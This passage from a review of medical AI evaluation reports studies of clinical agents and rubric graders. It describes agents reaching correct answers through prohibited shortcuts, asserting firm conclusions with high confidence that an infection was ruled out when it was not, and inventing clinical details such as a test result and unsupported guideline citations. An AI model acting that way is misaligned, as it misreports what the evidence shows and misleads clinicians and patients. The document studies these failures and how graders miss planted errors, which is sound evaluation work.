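| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 96.4% |
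| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 90.3% |

Every system reached some of its correct answers through a prohibited shortcut. The share ranged from about one in sixteen for GPT-5.5 to one in five for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than four points behind the leader on accuracy but more than thirteen behind on defect-free accuracy. Yet it was also the least likely of the sixteen systems to give a firm answer where none was justified.

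One case resembles the BNP failure. A patient with cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, came into hospital confused because the liver was no longer clearing toxins from the blood. Such episodes usually have a trigger, and the question was whether the record established one. In a shorter article about the benchmark, subtitled *Clinical AI Agents Can Be Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain that the systems found real evidence of possible triggers. The patient had stopped taking the drug that removes the toxins, and had abnormal levels of salts in the blood and injured kidneys. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid is the most dangerous possible trigger, and doctors can rule it out only by taking a sample with a needle. Nobody had taken one, so the correct answer was "lack of data".

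Thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a firm answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them asserted that the patient did not have the infection, relying on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid. A reader would still find this persuasive, since all three are real tests for infection.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still answered "no" when the correct answer was "lack of data". It was the only system to meet the criterion for raising the alarm about a trigger that nobody had investigated, and it took no prohibited shortcut. The three systems that answered correctly met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. One of them gave a confidence of 95% and another gave 0%.

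Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too rarely. The systems gave firm answers in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases that did not justify one, but abstained in only 7.3% to 16.5% of the cases that the record could settle. However, these percentages imply about 150 cases of the first kind and 600 of the second, so Claude Opus 5 gave roughly 48 unjustified firm answers and abstained unnecessarily about 63 times. A smaller set of 148 cases, more than a third of which did not justify a firm answer, supports their conclusion better. All sixteen systems showed the same imbalance toward firm answers in that set.

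Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high did not help much. Its accuracy on the smaller set rose from 71.6% to 72.3%, which is well within chance variation. Repeated attempts did not reliably expose the errors either. Five systems attempted every case in this set three times, and they gave the same wrong answer all three times in 13.5% to 20.9% of cases, depending on the system.

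The exact scores warrant caution. Three models, including GPT-5.5, supplied the reference answers, and clinicians settled only the eleven cases where all three disagreed. Clinicians who checked a sample of 70 reference answers agreed with 64, but they worked from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves. GPT-5.5 also judged whether systems had taken shortcuts. It judged very long logs one part at a time, and a shortcut in any part counted, so systems that produced long logs had more chances to fail. In the cirrhosis case, the absence of a fluid sample is a fact about the record, but the judging model decided which systems took the shortcut and which criteria they met.

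Models may also rush to a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and had to list the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, but most models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Rao and colleagues attribute this to premature closure, or settling on one diagnosis while others are still possible.

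The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because an answer failed unless it included every correct condition and no incorrect one. A list with eight of nine correct conditions counted as a failure. On the more lenient accuracy measure, the models still scored much lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, by about 21 percentage points. However, the strict rule doesn't separate lists that are too short from lists with a wrong entry, and only the short lists suggest premature closure. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

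Jiang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 750 questions that ask how much a new finding should change belief in a diagnosis, and compare models' answers with those of an expert panel. The ten models tested chose the most extreme changes too often and "no change" too rarely. A model with that tendency would give too much weight to each new result, even when its list of possible diagnoses was complete.

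### Invented support

The overt hallucinations that made early chatbots notorious are now rare in some settings. Chatrath and colleagues found that between 98.5% and 100% of the patient, admission and note numbers in the systems' reports appeared in the records the systems had retrieved. But the cited evidence failed to support between 3% and 13% of claims about the patients, depending on the system. Among these unsupported claims, those that went beyond the evidence outnumbered those that contradicted it by between three and five to one.

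Citations of clinical guidelines were worse. The cited passage supported the claim in only 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the system. Almost all the citations pointed to a real passage, but Gemini 3.5 Flash produced 303 that did not and the open-weight model MiniMax-M3 produced 159. The true support rates may be somewhat higher, because the judging model sometimes rejected citations that nearly matched the source word for word.

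*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026), a database conference workshop paper, looked for invented details in advice to patients. It used 39 cases, each in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and one that added examination findings and test results. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, and four small open models had to say how urgently each patient needed care and explain why. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then checked each explanation for clinical details the patient had not given.

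ChatGPT Health's answers gave an acceptable level of urgency in 84.6% of the cases, the best result of the five, but the checking model flagged added details in 69.2% of ChatGPT Health's explanations. The clearest example in the paper comes from the much weaker Mistral 7B. A 29-year-old man wrote that he had had routine blood tests and felt fine, but gave no results. The model's answer included an invented high INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, and listed a problem with his liver or medication as a possible cause. It also included the reassurance that a recent cold could explain the result. Everything in the answer about the INR would have been reasonable if the result had been real.

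Marimuthu and colleagues made the check deliberately strict, so it flags legitimate inferences and warnings about symptoms that might develop, as well as invented facts. Good explanations often contain such inferences and warnings, so the 69.2% figure for ChatGPT Health should not be read as the share of its explanations that contain invented facts. Another of their examples shows how difficult it is to separate invented facts from legitimate inferences. A new father described weeks of crying and frightening thoughts of suicide, and Mistral 7B suggested postpartum depression. The researchers label this a biologically impossible diagnosis, but doctors recognise depression in fathers after a birth.

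The checking model may also be unreliable. It rated ChatGPT Health's reasoning as supporting the urgency level the system chose in only 52.6% of cases, which is surprisingly low for a system that mostly chose correctly. Marimuthu and colleagues report that more accurate systems added more details, but this pattern depends on the best and worst of the five systems. Mistral 7B came second to last on both measures.

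Comparisons within one system are more informative because both sides face the same strict check. When the patient's message included examination findings and test results, ChatGPT Health became more accurate, but the share of its explanations with flagged details rose from 48.7% to 89.7%. Extra data gives a model more to interpret and perhaps more to embellish. Length seems to matter too. When Gemma 2 9B was limited to two or three sentences, the share of flagged explanations fell from 56.4% to 25.6%, while accuracy fell by only 3.9 percentage points.

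Human readers can tell an inference from an invention more reliably than a small model can. In the study by Kim and colleagues, seven annotators checked five models' answers about 20 hospital cases for hallucinations. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6% for putting events in order, 18.7% for interpreting laboratory results and 22.0% for suggesting diagnoses. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not hallucinate on the diagnosis task. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

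The kinds of error are more likely to have persisted. One answer about a patient with cancer did not mention a very high lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. A timeline for a patient with opioid addiction left out the patient's use of oxycodone and cocaine. Kim and colleagues blame most hallucinations on faulty causal or temporal reasoning, and a later version of their paper gives its share as 64% to 72%. Annotators can't observe what a model has learned, so they are judging the most likely cause. The tasks also make this result more likely, because the case record supplies most of the facts and the model has to connect them. Even so, the explanation fits the digoxin and kidney cases, where the prompt contained every fact the models needed.

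### Models that match or beat physicians

These results don't show that doctors would do better. No physicians answered the five cases from Ismail and colleagues, and Chatrath and colleagues warn against reading their benchmark as a comparison with humans. Doctors can also score low on a demanding rubric. In the Chinese benchmark described earlier, physicians' answers met only 34% of the criteria.

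Models have done well in direct comparisons with physicians. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 in five experiments on clinical reasoning, against a baseline of several hundred physicians. They also had the model and experienced physicians give opinions on 76 real cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. According to the medical publisher JMIR, the two doctors who assessed these opinions did not know which came from the model. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall, using only the electronic records available at the time. At the first stage, when the least information was available, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55%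 for the two physicians, according to the news site The Slop.

One of those cases is almost the reverse of the BNP failure. The Slop describes a patient with a blood clot who was not improving, and whose medical team suspected that the anticoagulant drugs were failing. The model noticed a history of lupus in the record, which could explain inflammation in the lungs, and it was right. So a model can reject the obvious explanation because of an overlooked fact. Since o1 is older than any model that Ismail and colleagues tested, those models are unlikely to have failed because they were poor at diagnosis in general.

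The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different things. The emergency-department comparison measured whether the diagnosis was right. An answer could give the right diagnosis and still misreport a laboratory value or falsely claim that someone had ruled out an infection. Jiang and colleagues add that the model worked only from text, without seeing or examining the patient. The physicians giving second opinions had the same restriction, so the comparison was fair, but it does not show how the model would compare with a doctor at the bedside.

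Evidence from everyday care is also encouraging. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a language model that advised clinicians in African primary care. Of roughly 1,470 outputs, 83% covered alternative diagnoses well or rightly supported the clinician's own list, and 94% added a new diagnostic insight. For a young woman whose clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose, the model identified signs of anaemia in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency.

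Another 15% of the outputs only partly considered the alternatives. For example, the model advised on treating sinusitis in a five-year-old who had been snoring for a month, but didn't mention that enlarged adenoids might be the cause. Only 24 outputs, or 1.6%, had major gaps in reasoning or misleading information. In one of them, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Such pain can come from appendicitis, but also from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal if missed.

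## Does a rubric score fall when a clinical error is planted in the answer?

The score usually does not fall. Farrow and colleagues took model answers to HealthBench questions, changed one clinical detail at a time, and had the benchmark's standard grader mark both versions. The score fell for 31% of the changed answers, stayed the same for 58% and rose for 11%. The model that planted the errors was not given the rubric, so any criterion that covered an error did so by chance.

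### A first test with ready-made pairs

Farrow and colleagues began with a simpler experiment, in which the true and false answers already existed. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,000 such pairs, built from a collection of questions based on the titles of medical research papers. The correct answer is the conclusion of the paper's abstract. A language model wrote the false answer, keeping it within 10% of the correct one's length. Three other small models then tried to pick the more accurate answer without seeing the abstract. A false answer is "hard" if it fooled all three, "medium" if it fooled two, and "easy" if it fooled one. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still uses MedHallu to test whether models can tell the two answers apart.

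This dataset uses "hallucinated" broadly. Pandit and colleagues label 76% of the false answers as misreadings of the question, such as a reply about vitamin C and sepsis that is true but leaves out whether the vitamin improves survival. Only 0.5% of the false answers contain fabricated evidence. Another of their examples, the claim that aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels, better illustrates a subtle confabulation.

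Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs, after dropping those whose correct answer made sense only to someone who had read the study. They scored every answer with three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric applies the same 12 handwritten criteria, such as medical accuracy, to every question. The OpenRubrics program writes about 8 criteria for each question but phrases them as universal principles. The RubricHub program writes about 29 per question and names the facts the answer should contain.

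Their measure is the *paired AUROC*, the share of pairs in which the correct answer outscores the false one, with ties counting half:

paired AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ pairs

When GPT-4.1 graded the 195 hard pairs with RubricHub's criteria, the correct answer scored higher in 151, the two tied in 7, and the false answer scored higher in 37. Counting each tie as half gives (151 + 3.5) ÷ 195, or 0.792. A perfect rubric would reach 1. A value of 0.5 is chance level, which a rubric would also reach if it gave both answers the same score every time.

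The table shows the result for all 490 pairs, with the hard pairs in brackets.

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as grader | Llama3-70B as grader | GPT-4.1 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.583 (0.397) | 0.649 (0.500) | 0.794 (0.641) |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 (0.513) | 0.658 (0.582) | 0.669 (0.580) |
| RubricHub | 0.785 (0.736) | 0.817 (0.767) | 0.826 (0.792) |

With the generic rubric, the result depended a lot on the grader. Qwen3-14B, the smallest, preferred the false answer in 47% of the hard pairs and the correct one in 26%. With RubricHub's criteria, the three graders came within about 0.04 of each other. Farrow and colleagues conclude that specific criteria make up for gaps in a grader's knowledge, which seems right. But GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the generic rubric, so tailoring a rubric to the question is not enough. The generic rubric at least makes accuracy an explicit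 criterion, and GPT-4.1 probably had enough medical knowledge to apply it.

To find out which RubricHub criteria separate an answer from the version with a planted error, the paper removed every criterion that could be checked in a reference book. GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Some of this drop comes from simply having fewer criteria. The fact-checking criteria were 79% of the total, so removing them left about 6 per question. A rubric that short will produce more ties whatever it contains, so removing the same number of criteria at random would have been a fairer comparison. Individually, 18.5% of the fact-checking criteria separated the two answers, against 15.0% of the rest. The paper's claim that fact-checking criteria are twice as likely to separate them leaves out criteria that neither answer met.

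Conditions were also unusually favourable to the rubrics. The correct answer came from an abstract, and RubricHub wrote its criteria with access to the rest of that abstract. Rubric authors don't normally have a text that nearly contains the answer. A small model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well as the rubrics.

### Planting an error in a real answer

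The main experiment used HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, with their own rubrics and graders. Farrow and colleagues produced each pair in five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 answers a benchmark question.
2. Two other models decide independently which of 13 types of error would fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that states a dose. An error type goes forward only if both models agree.
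3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserts one error of that type and leaves the rest of the answer alone.
4. A program checks the size of the edit. For a dosage error, the model may delete at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six.
5. GPT-5.6 Luna checks that the answer contains exactly one new error of the right type, that it could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still reads fluently. An answer that fails gets one more attempt.

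In one worked example from the planting instructions, a 41-year-old's asthma has flared up after a chest infection. The original answer recommends 40 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, once daily for five days. The altered answer recommends 5 mg, too little to treat the flare, and leaves the advice about inhalers, warning signs and follow-up unchanged. In another example, the altered answer cuts a course of blood thinners from three months to three weeks. The answer mentions the duration twice, so the model must change both mentions, or the contradiction would reveal the error.

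This procedure gave 6,344 pairs across the three benchmarks. To check that the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers read each pair, with the edit highlighted, and said whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

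| Error type | What the edit does | Reviews answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage error | Changes a dose, interval or duration | 100% |
| Threshold error | Changes a cut-off or target that decides whether to act | 100% |
| Under-triage | Tells a patient who needs medical attention to wait | 100% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 94% |
| Treatment error | Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% |
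| Omission | Removes a critical step or warning | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Replaces the diagnosis with an incorrect one | 78% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a diagnosis that nobody has tested for | 72% |
| Over-triage | Sends a patient with a minor complaint to urgent care | 72% |
| Overconfidence | Removes doubt that the evidence calls for | 67% |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends a finding to people it did not cover | 67% |
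| Failure to seek information | Removes a necessary question or test | 56% |
| Evidence fabrication | Adds an invented study, statistic or guideline | 50% |

Each type has only nine pairs, so small differences in the table mean little. Both reviewers said yes when an answer about a child's ear infection suggested aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children. They disagreed about an answer on hair transplants that cited an invented registry study for a correct success rate. One thought the patient still had enough accurate information to decide, and the other thought the false evidence might persuade the patient to consent. They agreed on only 36% of pairs for fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage, compared with 84% for the other nine types.

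Farrow and colleagues call all 13 types hallucinations, although omission and failure to seek information only remove text.

### How often the score changed

Ties were the commonest outcome on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
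| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how often the rubric catches the error, because scores also change by chance. When Farrow and colleagues ran the same grader over the same answers on another day, 13% of the pairs changed outcome. Chance should raise the score about as often as it lowers it, so subtracting the rises from the falls better estimates how often the error itself lowered the score: about 20% of the time on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional. The AUROC gives the same information, since it equals 0.5 plus half of that difference.

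The averages combine error types with very different results. The next table gives the HealthBench results for each error type except failure to seek information, which has only six pairs. The last column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion covering the altered content.

| Error type | Pairs | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
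| Under-triage | 55 | 73% | 24% | 4% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Treatment error | 233 | 61% | 34% | 6% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 44 | 57% | 39% | 5% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage | 103 | 47% | 42% | 12% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission | 226 | 34% | 56% | 11% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 211 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Dosage error | 146 | 20% | 69% | 12% | 0.541 | 72% |
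| Overconfidence | 73 | 18% | 73% | 10% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Additional diagnosis | 42 | 19% | 67% | 14% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Threshold error | 228 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Evidence fabrication | 436 | 19% | 66% | 16% | 0.516 | 95% |

Wrong doses and wrong thresholds are the most worrying error types. Every reviewer who saw one said it could change the patient's care, yet rubric scores detected neither type better than chance on any of the three benchmarks. The error types ranked in a similar order on LiveMedBench. On HealthBench Professional, rubric scores detected only missed contraindications, treatment errors and omissions, with a highest AUROC of 0.604.

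The gap between under-triage and dosage errors depends partly on which model plants them. The AUROC for under-triage was 0.721 when Qwen3.6-Flash planted the errors and 0.686 when DeepSeek-V3.2 did, while the AUROC for dosage errors was about 0.56 with both. Scores fall more often for under-triage than for a wrong dose, but the difference may be smaller than the table suggests.

### Why a wrong dose costs so little

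Physicians write the criteria before the answer exists. For a question about chest pain, a physician will probably write a criterion about seeking emergency care, because urgency clearly matters. An answer with advice to wait would fail that criterion. But the physician can't know which drugs, doses and cut-offs will appear in the answer, let alone which unrelated disease might be added to the diagnosis. Covering all of these would take a separate criterion for each one that could appear.

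Farrow and colleagues tested this explanation by having three language models label each question-specific criterion in HealthBench as relevant or irrelevant to the planted error. The models' majority vote labelled 8% of the criteria relevant, and two thirds of the altered answers had no relevant criterion. Irrelevant criteria distinguished the original answer from the altered one no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508 per criterion. The AUROC was 0.609 for relevant criteria and 0.541 for the generic criteria that HealthBench shares between questions.

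A rubric can miss an error even when it has a relevant criterion. For dosage errors, relevant criteria had an AUROC of only 0.616, likely because the labelling rule counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug, even if it didn't state the right dose. "Recommends a short course of prednisolone" would count as relevant, and the 5 mg answer would meet it. The share of dosage errors without an adequate criterion must therefore be higher than 72%.

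Treatment errors don't quite fit the pattern. Almost half had no relevant criterion, but the score fell for 61% of them. Generic criteria seem to explain this, because they separated answers with the error from those without it about as well as the relevant specific criteria did (0.667 and 0.677). A grader given the criterion "follows medical guidelines" can use its own knowledge to recognise a treatment that contradicts common practice. For doses and thresholds, the generic criteria were no better than chance.

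The same thing happens outside medicine. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an example in which several attempts at a spreadsheet task contain the right totals, but one uses a formula that will update and another uses a pasted number that won't. No criterion checks for this difference, so the attempts get the same score.

A longer rubric does not solve the problem by itself. On HealthBench, ties became rarer as the number of criteria grew, but the extra criteria often moved the score in the wrong direction. Among pairs with different scores, the original answer scored higher in 88% of pairs when the rubric had 2 to 6 criteria and in 68% when it had 16 or more. The AUROC was 0.573 for the shortest rubrics and 0.597 for the longest, a difference within the margin of error.

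This makes HealthBench Professional's poor result harder to explain. Farrow and colleagues suggest that it is partly due to having only about two criteria per question. But HealthBench's shortest rubrics did better, so something else must contribute, possibly the way the criteria are built. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an audit of clinical rubrics, flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as "non-atomic", meaning that one criterion bundles several requirements. If the original answer misses one requirement in a bundle, it fails the whole criterion, and an error planted in another part of the bundle can't lower the score further. By the audit's own account, its detection rates depend strongly on which model does the flagging.

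### Two attempted repairs

Since missing criteria were the main problem, Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 descriptions into additional criteria worth −7 points each, so that the grader had to look for a dosage error, an unsupported extra diagnosis and so on in every answer. With these criteria, GPT-4.1 recognised 91% of fabricated evidence, 86% of over-triage and 62% of treatment errors. It recognised only 2% of omissions, 17% of threshold errors and 31% of dosage errors, for which the criterion did not give the correct dose.

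The 91% is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 can recognise fabrication, because it seems to have treated almost any added study as invented. When Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of the 30 fabricated. In some cases the reason it gave was that a study dated 2026 must be fictional because 2026 was in the future. It also rejected eight out of ten real studies from before 2024. Fewer than 2% of the original answers met any of the new criteria, apart from failure to seek information, which GPT-4.1 found in 45% of them. The originals were probably not flagged for fabrication because few of them cited a study.

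The other repair gave the grader outside evidence. A retrieval checker splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and decides whether the results support it. Farrow and colleagues ran a simple version on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The checker extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases. Overall, it flagged about 78% of the errors that had not lowered the rubric score.

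However, the checker also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. According to the appendix, it checked only the original wording of the passage that the edit changed, not all of the 30 or so claims in the answer. If that is right, it rejected more than half of the unaltered passages. Nobody had verified the originals, so some may have been wrong, but probably not half. The check helped most with fabricated evidence, where it flagged every planted error, and with dosage errors, where it flagged 83% of the altered passages and 56% of the originals. For thresholds, it flagged 61% of the altered passages and 53% of the originals, which is hardly a difference.

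### How well planted errors stand in for real ones

The overall AUROC depends partly on the mix of the 13 planted error types, and real models' mistakes aren't drawn from that list. Fabricated evidence accounts for 23% of the HealthBench pairs, and reviewers often doubted that it would affect the patient. Leaving out all four types that reviewers disputed raises the HealthBench AUROC only from about 0.59 to 0.62, if every pair counts equally, so errors that a rubric may be right to ignore explain little of the low AUROC. Leaving out the two kinds of omission as well makes no further difference. The AUROC would be much higher if treatment errors and under-triage dominated the mix, and lower if wrong numbers did. We can't tell from the study which mix is closer to the errors that models make unprompted.

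The planting procedure also favors subtle errors, because the checks reject any edit that breaks the flow of the text, so the results are a better guide to subtle confabulation than to medical error in general. Each altered answer also has only one new error, whereas a bad real answer may have several, making it more likely that a rubric criterion covers at least one of them.

The lack of verification matters less for the main comparison than for the retrieval check. If o3's original answer already contained a mistake, the altered version usually contains that mistake plus another, so it should still score lower. The comparison is unreliable only if an edit happens to correct a mistake.

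The choice of grader matters somewhat more. On HealthBench pairs with errors planted by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.608, GLM-5.2 had 0.619 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.656. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better at detecting additional diagnoses (0.780, against 0.512 for GPT-4.1), so a capable grader can sometimes detect an error that no rubric criterion covers. It was no better at detecting threshold errors, for which all three graders were between 0.53 and 0.55. Each grader gave the altered answer a lower score in at most 41% of pairs. Farrow and colleagues did not test physicians as graders.

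Errors were also easier to detect in answers from weaker models. The AUROC was 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B, whose answers scored only 0.185 on HealthBench, compared with 0.621 for Kimi K3 and 0.608 for o3. Length explains perhaps two fifths of this gap, because o3's answers were more than twice as long as OpenBioLLM-70B's and errors in longer answers lowered the score less often. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, rubric scores will become less sensitive to errors as models improve, when the remaining errors are also harder for readers to see.

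### Other tests with known flaws

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers much more heavily. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences or added irrelevant ones, and measured how the score changed as they altered more of the answer. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench, a general benchmark. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. Lowering the score by a quarter often required changing more than 35% of the sentences.

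The apparent contradiction between the result for reversed sentences and Farrow and colleagues comes mostly from a difference in how much of the answer was altered. If the slope is the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, then reversing one sentence in an answer of twenty would lower the score by only about 0.02 on average, and many answers' scores would not change at all. A benchmark can therefore pass a test in which half the answer is turned into nonsense and still miss a single wrong drug dose.

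The result for irrelevant text agrees more directly. Padding, an invented study and an unsupported extra diagnosis all add material the rubric's author had no reason to expect, while the original text still earns its points. *RubricRobustness* counts a steady score after padding as a failure, which is partly a matter of taste because padding is harmless. An unsupported diagnosis can do harm, so the score should fall when one is added.

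How researchers choose the flaw also affects the result. According to Farrow and colleagues, an earlier medical rubric generator was tested by telling a model to introduce an error that contradicted the rubric. This shows whether a grader can apply a criterion, but the rubric always has a criterion that covers the error. FBI, a 2024 test of model graders, planted flaws in good answers to general questions, and the graders missed the drop in quality more than half the time. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) extends the method to AI agents that order drugs and tests through electronic health records. It compares six open-weight models, used as judges, with the benchmark's own grader and a rule-based checker.

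Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, planted flaws in the rubric instead of the answer, inserting 720 known defects into sound rubrics and trying to identify them from statistical signals. Their method named the right kind of defect 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a leading language model asked directly. They also examined 48 rubrics that experts had written for two non-medical benchmarks. Ten gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential. In a clinical rubric with weights like these, even an error that a criterion covers might barely lower the score.

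## Can a grader notice an error that the rubric does not name?

A criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers every false statement an answer could contain, but it gives the grader no facts to compare with the text. The grader has to notice the false sentence and know the correct fact. In the planted-error experiment by Farrow and colleagues, graders using generic criteria distinguished sound answers from altered ones only slightly better than chance. The grader in that experiment was usually GPT-4.1, so other models, or physicians, might do better.

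### Judges that approved failed answers

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) examined whether good writing hides medical errors. They prepared five versions of 40 case reports of rare diseases. One was the full report, one left out the name of the diagnosis, and three removed more and more of the clues that pointed to it. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model specialised in medicine, diagnosed every version. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including communication and diagnostic precision (whether the diagnosis was right).

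With most of the clues removed, GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, but its communication score was still 0.881. The paper calls the difference between these scores the illusion gap. The missing clues explain part of the low precision, since a case without its main clues may no longer support any diagnosis. A good answer would include that caveat, but Ajmal M. and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini often kept giving confident, well-structured explanations. Overall, communication and precision had a correlation of 0.48, so good communication was only a weak sign of a correct diagnosis.

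The researchers then tested whether language models would catch the failures. They collected 142 answers that the clinicians had scored 0.25 or lower and had four models score them with the same rubric. The models saw the complete case and the correct diagnosis, which made the task easier than applying a generic criterion unaided. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as approval.

| Judge | Failed answers it scored | Approved |
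|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |

These judges are weak. Three of them have about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so their approval rates provide little evidence about the graders that major benchmarks use. An approval rate for failures also doesn't measure how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones. HuatuoGPT-o1 approved every failure it scored, but a judge that approved every answer would have the same rate.

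The set-up may have misled the judges too, because they read each model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses, the right one appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A judge that knew the right diagnosis could find it there and give credit, a mistake that a judge who saw only the final answer could not make. In one of HuatuoGPT's cases, the reasoning contained clues to pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the answer named duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The automated judges gave full marks and the clinicians gave zero.

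### Finding one wrong term in a science answer

Wang and colleagues' test with altered science answers more closely resembles grading with a generic criterion, because the judge gets no answer key. The 1,001 original answers are popular replies from a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit. A language model reversed the meaning of a sentence or replaced a technical term, and human annotators kept only the alterations that were plausible and false. The judge then had to say whether an answer contained a factual error.

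GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the nine models, Gemma-3-27B, reached 71%. Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 90% of the false answers, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones, so as a grader it would take accuracy points from many sound answers. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 41% of the false answers and about 18% of the sound ones, so it would award accuracy points to many false answers.

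Six of the nine models became less accurate when they saw the true and false versions of an answer together instead of judging one answer at a time, even though the error was the only difference between the versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 60%, while Gemma-3-12B's rose from 65% to 71%. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right, fell from 0.67 to 0.53. Accuracy is the safer comparison because the researchers seem to have averaged F1 differently in the two tasks. Every model has the same F1 for true answers as for false ones in the side-by-side task, but not when judging one answer at a time.

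Wang and colleagues suspect that models compare the two answers superficially. GPT-4o's results could also be explained more simply if it picked the same position, such as the second answer, in most pairs. Either way, the fall matters more for evaluations that ask which of two answers is better than for rubrics, where the grader normally sees one answer at a time.

A grader can also mark down a faulty answer because of an imaginary error, and a test based on scores would count that as a detection. When told that an answer contained a replaced term, GPT-4o located it only 47% of the time. Among the open-weight models, 61% of the wrong guesses pointed to text unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term.

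None of these models is newer than the GPT-4o generation, and the questions cover science in general. Some of the original Reddit replies may contain mistakes, and correctly flagging one would look like a false alarm.

### Newer graders with the criterion in front of them

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on an easier task, in which the criterion states what to look for. It includes 3,486 decisions about whether an answer meets a criterion. These come from instruction-following benchmarks, so they test general grading skill rather than medical knowledge. The hard set contains 1,452 decisions on which four judge models still disagreed after a second look.

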